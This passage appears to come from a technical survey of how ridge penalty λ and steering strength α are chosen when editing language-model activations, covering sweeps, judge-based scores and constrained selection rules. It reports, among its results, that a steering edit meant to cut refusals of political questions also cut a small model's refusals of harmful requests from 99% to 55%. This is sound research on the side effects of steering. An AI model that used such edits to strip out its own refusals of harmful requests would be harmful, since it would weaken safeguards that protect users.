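The discrepancy principle is difficult to apply to edits because the error e depends on λ, the value that the principle is supposed to determine. Some of the error comes from the curvature of the network and grows with the length of the edit, and a lower λ gives a longer edit. A researcher can partly avoid this problem by running the edited model as far as the later layer and comparing the actual change with t. This measures the residual instead of predicting it, but it does not measure fluency.

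Reconstruction error is a reasonable criterion for choosing the regularisation strength, λ, when the aim is reconstruction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a ridge-regularised pseudoinverse to recover a structured code from a network's activations, and describes setting λ correctly as crucial. It tests values of λ on batches of 128 activations, comparing the recovered codes with the known ones, until it has narrowed λ to within about 10%.

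A probe's predictive performance can also be nearly unaffected by λ. In *Detection Without Correction*, changing the hallucination probe's penalty setting by a factor of 10,000 changed its AUROC by at most 0.8%. Such a small difference gives little reason to prefer one λ to another, although the resulting directions may have different effects when used as edits.

### The behavioural sweep

The alternative is to edit the model at many settings and measure what it does. A careful sweep has six steps.

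1. **Standardise the data.** Subtract the mean activation and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that a few very large entries don't determine what the penalty shrinks. After solving, multiply each entry of the edit by its standard deviation to return to the network's units.
2. **Choose a grid for λ.** Express λ relative to the mean squared singular value, and try values ten times apart, such as 0.0001, 0.001 and so on up to 100. Add closer values where the results change quickly.
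3. **Cross λ with α.** For each λ, solve for the edit once and apply it at several strengths. Include α = 1, the edit as calculated, and strengths that give every λ an edit of the same length, such as 3%, 10% and 30% of a typical activation's length.
4. **Measure four things at each point.** These are the intended effect, the fluency of the text, performance on unrelated tasks, and the length of the edit compared with the ordinary variation between activations.
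5. **Add controls.** A random direction of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size would do. Direct substitution, which replaces the activation with one from a prompt that already produces the behaviour, shows whether an edit at that layer and position can work at all.
6. **Choose on one set of prompts and report on another.** Fix the selection rule before looking at the results.

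Comparing edits at equal α shows what a user of the method would get, while comparing them at equal length isolates the effect of λ on direction. How researchers set the length can affect which edits look best. In a grid search in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), scaling edits to the typical size of the activations gave the best average judge score, but a fixed strength often gave more responses with a large change.

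#### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. A researcher wants a model to write more formally and fits a map to calculate the edit. The headings of the last three columns give the length of the edit as a percentage of the activation's length. In those columns, the first number is the rise in formal replies, in percentage points, and the second is fluency on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Relative λ | Prediction error | Length at α = 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
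|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.31 | 90% | 1, 2.0 | 4, 1.9 | 9, 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 30% | 6, 2.0 | 22, 1.9 | 41, 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 10% | 18, 2.0 | 58, 1.8 | 66, 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.3% | 17, 2.0 | 54, 1.8 | 63, 0.9 |
| Random direction | – | – | 0, 2.0 | 1, 1.9 | 2, 1.4 |

Held-out prediction is best at λ = 0.01. At α = 1, the resulting edit is 30% as long as the activation, and the generated text scores only 1.2 for fluency. Shortening the edit to 10% of the activation's length restores fluency, but the effect is then only 22 points, so the edit's direction is also poor.

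Suppose the researcher requires a fluency of at least 1.7 and chooses the setting with the largest effect among those that qualify. That setting is λ = 1 at a length of 10%, with an effect of 58 points. If direct substitution gives 70 points, the edit achieves most of the effect possible at that layer and position.

At α = 1, the edit for λ = 100 would seem useless because it is only 0.3% as long as the activation, but multiplied by 33 it does almost as well as the best edit. With 100 prompts per cell, each formality score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 58% and 54% are effectively tied. The unrelated tasks could break the tie. If accuracy on maths questions falls by 1 point at λ = 1 and by 6 points at λ = 100, the smaller λ is the better choice.

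### Combined scores

The most common way to choose a steering strength is to combine effect and quality into one number. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, has a language model rate each response for presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. Without the fluency rating, a steered model could score well with disconnected fragments related to the concept and the instruction. Each rating uses a separate prompt, because a judge asked to rate everything at once usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction.

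Each rating is 0, 1 or 2. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a follow-up on the same benchmark, gives the combined score as the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. A fluent, relevant response that never mentions the concept therefore gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

The order of averaging changes the score. *Steering LLMs?* calculates the harmonic mean for each response and then averages the results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) first averages each rating over the test instructions and then takes the harmonic mean. Suppose one response expresses the concept in gibberish (2 for concept, 2 for instruction, 0 for fluency) and another is fluent but lacks the concept (0, 2, 2). Scoring each response separately gives an average of 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, and a combined score of 1.2,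 although neither response is good.

A single combined score also doesn't show which rating is low. A response with a faint concept (1, 2, 2) and one that barely follows the instruction (2, 1, 2) both score 1.5. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the same three ratings but keeps the concept score as the measure of effect and takes the harmonic mean of the other two as the measure of response quality. Plotting one against the other shows the whole trade-off. In *LangFIR* (2026), which steers a model into another language, the combined score is the accuracy of the output language multiplied by a measure of translation quality. It peaks at an intermediate α, because stronger steering still produces text in the right language, but the text no longer makes sense.

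Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with a random control and measures of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Some activation edits beat prompting on the AxBench score. But any activation method that had a larger effect than their main prompting baseline also did more damage, averaged across eleven side effects. Choosing a setting by a score based only on fluency and relevance can therefore harm abilities that nobody measured.

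Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* avoids this problem by choosing among 12 strengths, from 0.2 to 20, on five instructions and evaluating on the others. Five instructions are very few for ranking 12 settings, so the choice may depend heavily on chance, but the final score is still a fair test of the chosen strength.

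### Constrained rules

A constrained rule limits one quantity and optimises another, which makes the researcher's priorities explicit. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) first scans the layers coarsely, then tries finer steps of α at the best layer, and discards any setting where the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) takes the largest α that keeps the text coherent, because accuracy on the target style kept rising with α even after the text had collapsed into repetition.

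García-Ferrero and colleagues, whose ridge vectors change how often a model refuses political questions, automated such a rule in December 2025. They first set a target for how far the average refusal score must fall. Among the settings that reach the target, they choose the one that least disturbs 128 conversations in which the model had not refused. The disturbance is

average of |s′ − s|

where s is the average log-probability per token of the original answer without steering, and s′ is the same quantity with steering. Calculating it doesn't require generating new text, so the researchers can test many settings cheaply.

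The rule selects the number of layers to edit, the strength α, and whether to remove the activation's existing component along the vector before adding the edit. It does not select λ, but a researcher could add λ to the search without changing anything else.

This procedure protects only the behaviour that the 128 conversations cover. In the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, the edit chosen for the group's best method reduced political refusals from 92% to 24%, and the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the same procedure reduced political refusals from 89% to 33%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 99% to 55%. Including harmful prompts in the disturbance measure might have ruled out that setting.

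### Studies that vary λ itself

I found only two papers from 2025 and 2026 that vary a ridge penalty λ and measure the edited language model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probing and steering did not measure the fluency of generated text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* tests every combination of four values of λ and four of α, and uses a judge to compare the generated responses. The LessWrong post about the cheese Moon is a third, informal case.

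The spillover experiment steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards one value, such as social justice, without increasing the emphasis on others. The table shows the net effect in percentage points, which is how often the judge found more emphasis on the target value in the steered response than in the original, minus the average of the same figure for the other values.

| α | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
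|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.4 | 0.0 | below 2 | below 2 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 5.0 | −0.4 | −5.0 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 6.7 | below 2 | below 2 |
| 30 | −7.9 | below 2 | below 2 | 7.5 |

The best cell in the grid uses no regularisation. The paper attributes this to the matrix being inverted, which has only four rows and a condition number of 11.45, so there is little noise to suppress and the penalty removes signal. The explanation is sound in theory, but the grid is weak evidence for it because each cell uses only 20 questions and two target values, and the paper treats a 10-point swing as within the noise.

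A larger test in the same paper shows that much of the best cell's result was due to chance. With 100 questions per value and the same α, λ and type of direction, the net effects on those two values were 4.8 and 4.0 points, about a third of the 12.5 points in the sweep. The best result in a noisy grid usually overstates the true effect, so the final figure should come from new prompts.

The best λ also seems to rise with α, from 0 at α = 20 to 0.5 at α = 30. If that isn't noise, the length of the edits could explain it. The singular values of this matrix add up to 4, so with a condition number of 11.45 the smallest can be at most 0.28. A λ of 0.5 then leaves no more than 36% of the edit's component along the corresponding direction. Unless the researchers rescaled the edits, a larger λ made them shorter, and α can be larger when the edit is shorter. Comparing the cells at equal edit length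 would test this.

The results of García-Ferrero's group allow a rough comparison of two values of λ, because their ridge vector approaches the difference in means, rescaled to length 1, as λ grows. In three of four comparisons, the 80-billion-parameter model refused fewer political questions with λ = 0.01 than with the corresponding difference in means. In the fourth, it refused 67% with λ = 0.01 and 59% with the difference in means. The rule chose α and the layers separately for each vector, so λ was not the only difference.

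Other studies come close to the question without answering it:

- *RAPTOR* (2026) selects λ explicitly for its probes and recommends judging them on accuracy, stability of direction and computing cost. It then uses the probes for steering.
- *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) compares ridge with ordinary regression in a model of molecules. It prefers the unregularised direction for steering because a penalty may shrink or rotate it. But rotation can be an improvement, as it was for Sadeghi and Becker's probes.
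- *Tikhonov-Stabilized Bezier Representation Forecasting for Training-free Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) varies λ when predicting an image generator's internal states. Small values behave like the pseudoinverse and leave artefacts, large ones blur fine detail, and an intermediate value works best. This is the clearest case of failure on both sides, but the aim is to save computation, not to change behaviour.

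### Whether a range carries over

A relative λ removes differences of scale between layers, and Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed λ does not. But layers still differ in their weak directions and in how well they tolerate edits. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), fluency was notably low for edits at the first layer. A range of λ that works in a middle layer is therefore only a starting point for an early layer.

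The length of the edit relative to the activation probably transfers between models better than α does. In the spillover paper, edits of about 15% of the activation's length required α = 20 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and α = 26 in a 3-billion-parameter one. The type of direction that worked best differed between the two models even at the same relative length.

The working range can be narrower on new prompts, because the same strength may reduce fluency more. Yang and colleagues chose strengths on English prompts and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma model, a difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58 on the 0–2 scale. Fluency fell more in the other languages for 9 of the 13 methods compared. A researcher who tests only whether the concept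 still appears would miss this extra loss of fluency.

The best λ depends on sample size even after rescaling. When λ serves only to suppress noise, its best absolute value doesn't depend on the number of examples, but the squared singular values of the data matrix grow as examples are added. Each doubling of the data therefore roughly halves the best relative λ, so a fixed relative λ becomes too strong as the dataset grows. More data need not lower the best relative λ when a large λ helps for another reason, such as turning a probe towards the difference in means.

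A wide plateau is more likely to carry over than a sharp peak. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) fits ridge maps between clusters of activations, and its results hardly changed when λ varied from 0.001 to 0.1. This is evidence that those results don't depend on a precise choice of λ, but the study analyses activations rather than editing them.

### What to report

To reproduce a choice of λ, another researcher needs to know:

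- what the penalty shrinks (the edit, a map or a probe's weights), and whether it covers the constant
- whether the error term is a sum or an average over examples, and how many examples there are
- how the researchers centred and scaled the activations
- λ in absolute and relative terms, with the largest and smallest singular values
- α, any later rescaling, and the edit's length relative to the activation
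- the layers and token positions
- every setting tried, including those that failed
- the selection rule, the prompts used for selection and testing, and the results of the controls

Shu gives readers enough to interpret λ by reporting both the formula for the relative λ and the number of calibration examples. García-Ferrero's group reports λ = 0.01 but not the variances it is added to, so a reader can't tell whether the penalty was heavy or negligible. Reporting the failed settings also matters, because the best λ alone doesn't show where the working range ends.
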